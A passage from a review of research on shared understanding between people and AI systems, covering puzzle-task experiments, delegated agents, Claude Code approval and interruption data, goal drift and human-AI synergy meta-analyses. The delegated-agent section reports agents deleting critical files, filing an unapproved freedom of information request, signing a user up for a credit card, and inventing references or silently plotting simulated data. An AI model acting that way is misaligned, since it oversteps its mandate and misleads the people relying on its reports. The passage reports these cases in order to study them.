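In the first experiment, with 12 pairs, the helper saw the worker's progress immediately, with a three-second delay, or not at all. Pairs took an average of 51 seconds per puzzle with the immediate view, 69 with the delayed view and 75 with none, so the delay removed most of the benefit. The view helped more when the blocks had tartan patterns, which are hard to describe, than when they had plain colours.

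In the recordings, seeing the work area replaced spoken confirmation. When the helper could see it, the worker moved a block into the area, and the helper went on to say where it should go. Without the view, one worker said "I got it", which could mean that he had understood the description or found the block. The helper kept describing the block until the worker repeated this.

A view of the work can help by showing the helper whether the worker has understood the last instruction and how far the puzzle has progressed. To separate these effects, Gergle and colleagues ran a second experiment with 32 pairs, in which they sometimes flipped and rotated everything the helper saw. The helper could still compare the work with the target, but "to the left" no longer meant the same thing to both partners. When the view was changed this way, the average time rose from 37 to 86 seconds. Pairs used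 fewer phrases such as "to the right of it", but talked no more about whether a step was finished. Gergle and colleagues conclude that the rotation disrupted grounding and left awareness of the task intact. The slowdown is good evidence for the disruption, but the evidence that awareness was intact is weaker because it rests on finding no difference.

In a third experiment, with 24 pairs, the helper saw the whole work area, a part the size of four blocks, a part the size of one block, or nothing. Seeing one block is enough to agree on which block the worker has picked up, so any further gain from a larger view should come from keeping track of the whole puzzle. Gergle and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that shared visual information supports grounding and awareness independently.

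An owner and an agent can face a version of the rotated puzzle. Suppose both can open the project folder, but the owner sorts it by date and the agent lists it alphabetically. "Delete the top three" then refers to different files for each of them. Shared access lets both see the state of the folder, including how much is left to tidy, but they still have to agree on what their words refer to.

### The same kind of puzzle with a language model

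Poelitz and colleagues adapted this task for their benchmark. Forty people each worked by text chat with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that is now several generations old. Half of the people were helpers and half were workers. Half of each group had a shared view, which meant the helper received a picture of the work whenever the worker sent a message. The worker chose from 24 patterned pieces. After a practice round, each pair solved four puzzles that used the same four pieces in new arrangements, which gave them a chance to learn.

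Pairs with the shared view got significantly more puzzles exactly right, as expected from human pairs. But neither group became more accurate over the four puzzles. Human helpers with the view used fewer words as they went on, while the model's messages in the same role stayed about the same length. The model kept repeating phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern", which a person would soon shorten to "the checkerboard".

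When human pairs lose a shared view, they usually talk more to make up for it. These pairs of a person and a model used about as many words without the view as with it, and clarifying questions and repairs became less common. The model's behavior in the logs may explain why. When one person asked "is that right?", the model answered that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece. Even with the view, one person had to tell the model to rotate a piece and then repeat the correction in the next puzzle.

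Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking questions because the model didn't build on them. Another possible reason is that a mistake is hard to repair when neither partner can see it. The pairs who corrected each other less also got more puzzles wrong, so fewer corrections were not a sign of understanding.

People also adapted to the model's way of referring to things. As a worker, GPT-4.1 moved pieces by writing code that gave each one a number, and it mentioned these numbers in its messages. Some helpers started using the numbers in their own instructions, such as "put ID0 on 0,0". These instructions were precise, but the helpers had to remember which number belonged to which pattern or ask for a list.

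Each combination of role and view had only ten people. No human pairs used the same chat program, so the comparison with human pairs relies on older studies, many of which studied speech. Newer models may answer questions better and remember corrections. The benefit of the shared view is more likely to persist with those models because pairs of people benefit from it too.

### Five kinds of interaction

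The table applies these ideas to five common kinds of interaction. Entries in plain text have at least some support from studies, and those in italics are inferences.

| Interaction | Which understanding matters most | Evidence of understanding | Who bears the cost of repair | Route that suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single request | *Goal* | *Only the answer* | The person, who has to notice the mistake and ask again | Instruction, complete in one message |
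| Joint work on a document | *Preferences* | Changes that both can see | *Both, a passage at a time* | Demonstration, through edits and examples |
| Advice for a decision | *Problem* | *Reasons the person can check* | *The person, often after acting on the advice* | Explanation, with sources |
| Delegated work by an agent | *Situation, including whether the goal still holds* | Plans, questions and finished work | *The person, or whoever uses the work next* | *Written instructions, with conversation before costly steps* |
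| Physical work with a robot | *Situation, from moment to moment* | Each other's movements | Mostly the person, who gives way | Demonstration and practice together |

The second column is all inference because no study seems to have compared the four kinds of understanding across these settings. It is based on which kind is hardest to take for granted in each activity. For example, two people writing together can usually see each other's latest changes, but not which sentences the other most wants to keep.

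The evidence for single requests comes from the chat logs in which users kept rewording their requests, and from the finding that models do much better when they receive every detail at once. The evidence for advice comes from the experiment in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though explanations alone also made them trust wrong answers more.

Poelitz and colleagues review an older experiment in which people discussed the layout of a bank. Those who also wrote in a shared report later remembered the arguments for their solution better, but remembered the solution itself no better. Apparently, people took care to agree on the solution with or without a shared report, but let the arguments pass unless somebody objected. A shared document may therefore help most with matters that people wouldn't otherwise bother to check. It can also hide who wrote what, so Lindley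 and colleagues had agents put explicit markers around their additions to the team's papers.

The evidence on how partners' views affect physical work comes from pairs of people. People repairing a bicycle did better with an adviser beside them than with one on an audio and video link, and adding video to the audio made no significant difference, according to Poelitz and colleagues. What the camera shows seems to matter, since Gergle and colleagues cite a study in which instructors gave better guidance with a wide view of the work area than with a narrow one from a camera on the builder's head. The entry about giving way is based on the cooking game, where people learned to stay out of the agent's path, and people have a stronger reason to do so with a robot arm.

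One published scheme sorts interactions by the roles of the two parties. Dasgupta, Battula and colleagues (2026), in *Rationalize*, describe four pairs of roles for people who analyse data with an AI system:

- An explorer, who has no fixed question yet, works with a guide. They need to make their purpose, questions and points of view explicit.
- An investigator with a specific question works with an informant, which should show its evidence, its inferences and what follows from them.
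- A teacher works with a student, and either party can be the teacher. They need to bring out the concepts and assumptions that each relies on.
- A judge, always the person, decides whether a result is acceptable, while an advocate presents the evidence and the alternatives. They need to discuss consequences, assumptions and whose interests count.

The folder's owner might take all four roles in an afternoon, first looking for what is cluttering the folder, then asking what creates the duplicates, teaching the agent what counts as a draft, and finally deciding what to delete. Dasgupta and colleagues expect people to switch roles like this. They also suggest that people should be able to reject a particular part of the system's reasoning, such as an assumption or a source, which would be more useful than a thumbs-down on 105 files.

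They present the scheme as a conceptual framework and have not tested it with users. It depends on systems being able to state the assumptions they actually work from, and the model that praised the charter while hiring the cheapest crew suggests that they may not always do this. The scheme also assumes that a person is present to explore, question, teach or judge, so it is less suited to an agent working alone overnight.

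### What a delegated agent and its user need to tell each other

When a person hands a job to an agent and leaves, both lose most of the easy ways to check that they understand each other. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* lists what they need to tell each other in that situation. The list is based on experience building agents and on earlier research, not on an experiment.

The user has to convey what the agent should achieve, which preferences it should respect and what it should do differently next time. In one of the paper's examples, an agent treats a business trip as a holiday and books scenic flights and a resort far from the meeting. Telling an agent what to change is also harder than it sounds. In another example, a user points out that a program mishandles names with special characters, and the agent fixes this but breaks the sorting by date. The user then has to recheck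 everything that worked before.

The agent has to tell the user what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing, what side effects there were and whether it reached the goal. Even its abilities are hard to state accurately. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the tool in which it ran its code had no internet access, so when someone asked it to plot a public dataset about leaves, it plotted simulated data. The user needed to know when ChatGPT could browse the web, as well as that it could.

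Before acting, an agent can say too little or too much. The paper describes one agent that frees space on a server by deleting files nobody has opened for a while, including critical project documents that the user had meant to review. Another manages a social media account and reports every draft and schedule change. The user gets dozens of updates and misses the one saying that a post will now coincide with a sensitive industry event. The paper advises asking permission for actions that are expensive, irreversible or likely to go against the user's preferences, and perhaps going ahead with the rest. An agent managing a shared folder needn't announce that it will rename a file, but it should say that it plans to turn off synchronisation, because colleagues will otherwise wonder why their changes don't arrive.

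Approving a plan in advance doesn't cover steps the agent adds later. In one example, an agent that can't get data from a website starts filing a freedom of information request. The user might have welcomed the idea or been appalled by it, but had no chance to judge it when the work began.

Checking whether the agent reached the goal can also miss problems. An agent that books a cheap flight may have signed the user up for a credit card to get the discount. For larger jobs, it is hard to check even whether the agent reached the goal. A patient reader can find invented references in a 100-page literature survey. But the survey may also leave out an important author, and the reader can't tell from the text alone whether the agent searched everywhere it should have. The paper suggests that agents link their claims to sources and let users look through the steps they took.

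The list has no separate item for problem understanding. The folder agent could report its abilities, plans, progress, side effects and results, and the owner might still blame careless colleagues for duplicates that the synchronisation program had made. The agent should probably also report anything it has learned about the cause of the duplicates, especially if the job will be repeated.

### How often agents stop and people step in

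In Anthropic's data on Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

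| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
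| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

By these figures, at least 59% of the agent's stops were about what the person wanted or would allow. People interrupted most often to supply missing context or corrections (just under a third of cases), and seldom because they had changed their minds. However, the data cover single sessions, so they wouldn't show a goal that changed over several weeks. The shares are also approximate because Claude sorted the reasons into categories.

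New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop checking every step and start watching for trouble. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which go wrong more often.

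Having a person approve every step seems to be a poor check on an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for a single action but rejected 39% of plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. Even so, a click on "approve" looks like weak evidence that the person has understood what the agent is doing.

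Checking a plan is probably better than checking single actions, because a plan shows how the agent has interpreted the whole job. The difference between 3% and 39% exaggerates the advantage, though, because most single actions are routine and deserve approval, while a plan gives people many more things to disagree with.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The early 2026 figures on approvals and interruptions therefore describe a way of working that many users no longer follow.

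### When a plan stays on file and its meaning changes

When work lasts for weeks, a goal can remain on file after people have stopped pursuing it. Lindley and colleagues use the term "coordination continuity" for how well people and agents maintain a workable basis for acting together over time. In each of the three small cases they draw on, people had access to shared information but still lost track of what it meant.

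The first was a scientific team whose agent asked structured questions, one at a time, before analysing anything. Three team members gave different answers to one question and hadn't known that they disagreed. They settled such disagreements by talking around the screen, but much of the discussion never reached the written specification or the agent. Colleagues who later took over the work often received the code without the reasons for it.

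Members of a machine-learning team believed they were pursuing the same objective but had different ideas of what would count as success. They tended to discover this at the next meeting. Agents made this harder by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

The third case was the researchers' own group, which kept its goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts where both people and agents could read them. The agents consulted the goal files first. But the group's thinking had often moved on in meetings, and the goal files hadn't changed. (Programmers have the same trouble with outdated context files.)

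These cases are a convincing argument that the problem exists, but Lindley and colleagues acknowledge that they don't test a solution. The cases involve only a few knowledge workers, including the researchers themselves, and AI tools helped to analyse the material.

Lindley and colleagues distinguish a document, such as a goal or a plan, from its current status. A goal may be current or historical, and people may accept or oppose it. A document's status can differ between people and can change while the text stays the same. They describe how this happens with a four-step cycle: build, act, drift and rebuild.

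In the first week of March, the owner writes in a goal file that reviewers must be able to find the final documents on Friday the 6th. The agent asks about the 45 earlier drafts, and the owner says to keep them out of the reviewers' way. They agree that the agent will move drafts to "history" and tidy the folder every Monday. Nobody writes down that the drafts are also a record for the auditors.

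The agent moves the drafts, and the reviewers find what they need. This completes the goal, because there is no longer a review to prepare for, but the file still gives the same instruction.

**Drift.** At a meeting the following week, the team decides the folder will now serve the auditors, who want each draft next to its final version. The agent isn't at the meeting, and nobody edits the goal file. Every Monday the agent moves new drafts to "history", as agreed. The owner sees a tidy folder and assumes the agent knows about the auditors. The owner and the agent now understand the job differently, though neither has broken the agreement.

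In April, the disk is nearly full, and the agent considers deleting "history" because nothing in the goal file indicates that anyone needs it. But it then notices that the review date has passed and that somebody has created a subfolder called "audit". It tells the owner that the goal on file is for a review on 6 March and asks whether the folder is still for that. The owner explains about the auditors. The owner and the agent then rebuild their common ground by writing a new goal with its reason, marking the old one as historical, and putting the drafts back beside the final versions.

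Drift can be harmless. The owner might think the audit matters most while a colleague cares more about next year's grant, and both can work with the agent as long as their wishes don't conflict. They can also rebuild common ground without agreeing on everything, if they share enough for the next step.

An agent that asked about the goal every Monday would soon annoy people. Lindley and colleagues suggest checking at what they call consequential moments, when an action depends on something uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people. Deleting the drafts is one such moment. Handing the folder over to another person or agent is another, because the newcomer will have the files but won't know what was said in the meetings.

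The rule that a question is worth asking when *p* × *L* > *c* can also apply to a goal that may lapse over time. Suppose a recorded goal has a 5% chance of lapsing each week, so the chance that it has lapsed after *n* weeks is *p* = 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Suppose also that checking with the owner takes 2 minutes.

| If the goal has lapsed, undoing the action takes | Expected loss after 1 week | After 3 weeks | After 8 weeks |
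|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (renaming a file) | 0.05 minutes | 0.1 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| 20 minutes (moving the drafts) | 1 minute | **2.9 minutes** | **6.7 minutes** |
| 240 minutes (deleting the drafts) | **12 minutes** | **34 minutes** | **81 minutes** |

The agent should check wherever the expected loss is above 2 minutes (shown in bold). It never needs to check before renaming a file, and it should always check before deleting the drafts. It can move the drafts without checking after one week but should check after three, even though the action and the instruction are the same.

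Real goals don't lapse at a steady rate. The folder's goal was almost certain to hold until 6 March and very doubtful from the next day, so a date that has passed should count for more than the file's age in judging whether the goal still holds. The owner can help by writing an end date beside the goal and noting what should happen to the drafts afterwards.

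## Feeling understood, being understood, and the results of joint work

The owner of the project folder can feel that the agent has understood the job, the agent can actually have understood it, and the folder can be in good order by Friday. Each of these can happen without the others, and researchers measure them differently.

| Quantity | How researchers measure it | A possible result for the folder |
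|---|---|---|
| Perceived shared understanding | They ask the person. | The owner gives the agent 6 out of 7 for understanding what matters. |
| Actual agreement | They compare what the person meant with what the system took it to mean. | The owner and the agent separately sort 100 files into "keep" and "delete", and agree on 70. |
| Joint performance | They score the finished work, ideally also against what each party achieves alone. | The auditors ask for 20 files and find 19. |

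All three results could come from the same clean-up. The owner feels understood despite disagreeing with the agent about 30 files, and the auditors are nearly satisfied because they happened to ask for few of those files. Agreement doesn't guarantee a good result either. If the owner and the agent both believe that auditors only read spreadsheets, the two may sort all 100 files the same way and delete a comment thread that the auditors need.

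Actual agreement is the hardest of the three to measure, because someone has to establish what the person meant. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), researchers reviewed recorded puzzle games and marked by hand which piece the person intended each time. A placement scores 1 if the model chose that piece and 0 if it didn't.

*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) also classes references as pending when the partners haven't settled them yet. In conversations between people with different maps, it counts 9,435 aligned references, 3,403 pending ones and 239 misunderstood ones, where the partners had different landmarks in mind. A model that read only the conversation correctly classified 59% of the aligned references and 69% of the pending ones. When it also had both maps, it correctly classified 82% of the aligned references but only 52% of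 the pending ones. The model apparently treated landmarks that appeared on both maps as ones the partners had already agreed on.

Similarity between whole mental models is even harder to measure. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) describes research that used an index called Pathfinder C to compare people's mental models in a surveillance simulation, but notes that the artificial agents' mental models couldn't be evaluated.

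### What makes people feel understood

In *On the Same Page*, Liang and Banks (2025) surveyed 162 ChatGPT users to find out what people mean when they say that an AI system understands things as they do. They randomly assigned each person to describe either a successful or an unsuccessful conversation and paste in up to three turns of it. Participants then explained how their understanding of the situation and ChatGPT's had seemed similar and how they had seemed different. One researcher sorted the answers into themes, the other challenged the sorting, and they arrived at eight dimensions.

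| Dimension | What people judged |
|---|---|
| Fluency | Whether it grasped their words and intentions |
| Aligned operation | Whether it shared their goals, approach and point of view |
| Fluidity | Whether the conversation stayed coherent and adapted to them |
| Outcome satisfaction | Whether the answer was accurate and met their expectations |
| Contextual awareness | Whether it took account of the background and of real conditions |
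| Lack of humanlike abilities | Whether it failed to take the initiative or offer a personal view |
| Computational limitations | Whether it lacked a technical ability, such as access to current events |
| Suspicion | Whether they doubted its answers |

The last three came up only when people described differences. One participant complained that ChatGPT never asked whether it had fully answered the question, so some people take a missing grounding act as a sign that the system doesn't understand.

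The survey can show what people pay attention to, but not whether they were right. Its participants, who were students and volunteers from the researchers' networks and online forums, recalled conversations with one text-based product. The dimensions also mix understanding with results. If satisfaction with the answer is part of feeling understood, a questionnaire built on all eight dimensions will correlate with performance even if understanding contributed nothing to it. This matters to anyone using the questionnaire the researchers later published in *Perceived Shared Understanding Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*.

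Liang and Banks argue that feeling understood by an AI is probably more important socially than whether the AI really understands. That may be true of an AI companion, but an owner who feels understood can still lose the only record of who changed the travel budget.

People's impressions can be a poor guide to what a system has inferred. *PAIR* (2026) describes a conversational agent that estimates people's emotions. Users rated its understanding 5.45 out of 7 on average, but their ratings had little to do with how accurate its numerical estimates were. They never saw those estimates. They were judging the conversation, and many valued the agent's questions.

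Such gaps may arise partly from what psychologists call the illusion of transparency. According to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), speakers overestimate how visible their intentions are, so they give less information than listeners need. An owner who knows what they mean by "old versions" may find it hard to imagine another reading.

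Impressions are sometimes accurate, however. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who wrote code with an agent understood the code less well than people who used a chatbot, but extended it just as successfully. Their sense of how well they understood it matched their test results. Judging your own understanding of code is easier than judging a partner's understanding of you, though, because programmers can read the code, but the folder's owner can't read the agent's interpretation of a request.

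### Clarifying questions and less careful checking

A clarifying question can improve both actual and perceived understanding. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested whether asking one also changes how carefully people check the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as buying earbuds or planning a trip. The assistant asked half the participants two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half at once.

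Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In one case, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week and could choose whether to install it themselves. The researchers prepared the three answers in advance so that one met every requirement and the other two each broke one. A flawed answer might respect the participant's wish to install the lock but recommend one that took two weeks to arrive.

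| Average result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time spent deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions reduced reading time by 0.54 standard deviations and decision time by 0.42, and raised overall acceptance of answers by 0.38, all small to medium effects. Participants who had answered questions also saw less need to double-check, although they didn't report trusting the assistant more in general. They named the planted mistake in 30% of the flawed answers, compared with 38% for the other group, but this difference could be due to chance.

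Participants were more likely to miss a mistake when it was near something the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of answers when the mistake was in a part they had discussed, and 43% when it was elsewhere. In the folder example, an owner who has just told the agent to keep the drafts may see them safely in "history" and not notice that a colleague was still editing one.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange makes people feel that this part of the task is settled. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the participants had good evidence that the assistant understood their preference, and treated it as evidence about the requirement too. But the answers also followed the preferences people had just stated, which could make the answers look more carefully considered. To separate these explanations, the experiment would need a group whose answers matched their preferences without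 the assistant asking any questions, for example because it already had their preferences on file.

Some of the extra acceptance was deserved. Without questions, the assistant chose between the preference options at random, so people had more reason to ask for changes. More importantly, the researchers held the number of mistakes constant, whereas real questions can prevent some. At the acceptance rates in the table, people would accept 39 of 100 flawed answers without questions and 52 with them. Questions would therefore have to prevent a quarter of the flawed answers to keep accepted mistakes at 39, since 75 × 52% = 39. A question about "old versions" could easily prevent more than that, but one about the subfolder's name probably couldn't.

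The decisions had no real consequences for participants, who might have checked a lock for their own door more carefully. Participants still accepted the faulty part in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the specific mistake, and in 90% of the cases where they had only suspected that something was wrong.

An agent could counteract this by saying what its questions did not settle. For example, it could tell the owner, "You chose to keep the drafts, but I haven't checked whether anyone has them open," which gives the owner something specific to check. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that systems do extra checks on the parts they have asked about, where people are likely to check less.

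### Showing that the system is unsure

An agent can also warn the person that it may have misunderstood. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with recordings from their earlier puzzle benchmark of games in which a person directed GPT-4.1 without seeing its board. 210 people read these exchanges from the person's side and judged how likely the model was to have picked the intended piece, how confident it sounded, and whether they would accept the move. Each participant saw one of five versions.

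| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with doubt expressed when the model's own guesses were spread out | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the model's board | 65% | 30% |

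The model was right on 36% of these moves, but people who saw its original messages put the chance that it was right at 78% on average and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. These messages often just repeated the person's vague description, as the folder agent did when it reported that it had cleared out the "old versions".

A precise description of the piece cut the acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points without making people more suspicious of correct ones. The description helps because people can compare it with what they meant. Expressions of doubt cut acceptance by about another 21 points, and people then did roughly as well as those who could see the board. But the researchers used the right answers to add these expressions, and a working system wouldn't have those answers.

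In a more realistic version, Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to divide its belief among the available pieces, and added the doubt whenever that belief was widely spread. This flagged 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones, and acceptance of the correct ones fell from 87% to 49%. They conclude that misplaced doubt can do more harm than good. The overall results look worse than with the description alone, but the difference in how well people told right moves from wrong ones could be due to chance. The test was also hard, because on the moves chosen for the study, the model's stated beliefs were no better than chance at identifying its mistakes.

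The study also tested GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on similar decisions, and the three models' beliefs predicted their errors weakly at best. Their uncertainty grew as instructions became vaguer, as it should. But when the researchers added pieces that resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while uncertainty hardly changed. The models tended to settle on one of the similar pieces instead of dividing their belief among them. They also seldom asked for clarification.

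In the folder, an agent may therefore hesitate over "the old stuff" but confidently pick the wrong one of two nearly identical budgets. It would be safer for the agent to always name the exact file and its date, since this doesn't depend on detecting its own uncertainty. However, the participants judged someone else's recorded game, and they might pay less attention after reading fifty such descriptions in their own work.

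### Do people and AI do better together?

Better understanding would be especially valuable if it helped people and AI systems achieve more together than either could alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and both together.

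In the meta-analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If the better of the two averages 80 points alone and the spread is 10, a *g* of −0.23 means that they average 77.7 together.

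A person working with an AI can do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Suppose an AI agent alone sorts 90 of 100 files correctly and the files' owner alone sorts 70. When they work together, the owner overrules the agent on 15 files, correcting 4 mistakes and introducing 11. They sort 83 files correctly, 13 more than the owner alone and 7 fewer than the agent alone.

Results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination fell short of it (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and both together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse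 at judging when to trust the AI.

Most of these systems were older kinds of AI that couldn't hold a conversation, so the finding may not apply to current ones. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies tested the AI alone. The agents may have made mistakes that the researchers' small audits missed, and peer-reviewed experiments lag behind the newest models.

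Neither analysis measured common ground, so the losses could have occurred with or without it. The comparison with AI alone also makes more sense for hotel reviews than for the folder, because a review is fake or genuine whatever the participant thinks. Which drafts to keep depends partly on what the owner wants, so an agent that never consults the owner can't be sure it has done the job.

### People who are good at working with AI

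Some people may be much better than others at working with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 11,008 answers that 667 people gave to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They first answered questions alone, then with one of two models that are now old, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71%, and Llama alone 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's performance by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. In a second dataset, people received AI advice but couldn't discuss it, and on every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. This suggests that conversation helps, but the two datasets also used different tasks and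 AI systems.

The researchers estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. In both cases, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Suppose a question has difficulty 0 with or without AI. Ana's ability is 1 alone and 1.2 with AI, while Ben's is 0 alone and 1.5 with AI. Alone, Ana has a 73% chance of answering correctly and Ben has a 50% chance. With AI, Ana's chance rises to 77% and Ben's to 82%. Among the real participants, the two abilities correlated at only 0.34, so the weaker person alone can be the stronger one with AI, although people who did well alone still tended to do well with AI.

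To explain the difference, Riedl and Weidmann looked at theory of mind, the ability to represent what somebody else knows and intends. They had language models rate how much each person's messages took account of what the AI knew and could do. A message such as "you can't see my email, so here is what the auditors asked for" would presumably get a high rating. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but not clearly better alone. The AI also tended to give better responses on questions where a person's rating was above their own average.

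The ratings correlated modestly (0.22) with the part of people's ability to work with AI that was unrelated to their ability when working alone, which is about 5% of the variation. The estimate of how much more the ratings mattered with AI than without it was also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 1.26, which barely excludes zero. A narrower measure of theory of mind gave a clearer result.

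### Is common ground the cause?

These results fit the idea that common ground improves performance, but there are several other explanations. Riedl and Weidmann rated people's messages, but a message that supplies missing facts will get a better response whether its author was thinking about what the AI knew or just writes thorough messages. The link held when the researchers controlled for the messages' length, readability and spelling, but none of these measures whether a message contains the right facts. They acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

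Even if theory of mind is the cause, it isn't the same as common ground. Ana may know exactly what the AI can do while the AI has no information about what she knows. Riedl and Weidmann think this is roughly what happened, with people adapting to the AI but the AI not adapting to them.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, used prompts and training that raise models' scores on story-based tests of theory of mind, then tested GPT-4o and Llama on the same kind of questions with simulated users. None of the methods significantly improved the results, and overall accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.3 points. In simulated emotional support conversations, the methods improved GPT-4o's ratings, though real users often couldn't notice the gains. The accuracy results count against a simple link between a model's theory of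 mind and joint performance, but a model that does better on stories may be no better at working out what its own user knows.

Stronger models may also improve results. They could easily explain why joint work improves from one year to the next, but not why some people in Riedl and Weidmann's study did better than others with the same model. Dividing the work better may help too. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance. An owner who checks the scanned receipts and leaves the spreadsheets to the agent may get excellent results without the agent understanding why.

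People may also learn when the AI is right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which participants were given the correct answers as they went along. When participants got this feedback and the AI explained itself, the person and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, though the interval included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). No study had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible. If the pattern is real, it supports the value of understanding one's partner, but that understanding can be entirely on the person's side.

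Experiments with a shared view of a puzzle come closer to a causal test, because the researchers controlled who had the view, and pairs did better with it. But the view gave the helper new information about the work as well as common ground, so either could explain the improvement. Keysar's test avoids this problem by keeping the information the same. A similar test with an AI system would also have to keep the model and the division of work the same.

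For example, every agent could read the same project brief, written by the owner, and do the same part of the job. The researchers would tell half the owners that their agent had read the brief, and tell those agents that their owners knew. These owners could write "as in the brief" instead of explaining everything again, so they would probably finish sooner. They might also feel so well understood that they checked the work less, as people did after answering clarifying questions. The researchers should therefore plant a few mistakes in the agents' work, some of them on points the brief covers, and count how many each group misses.
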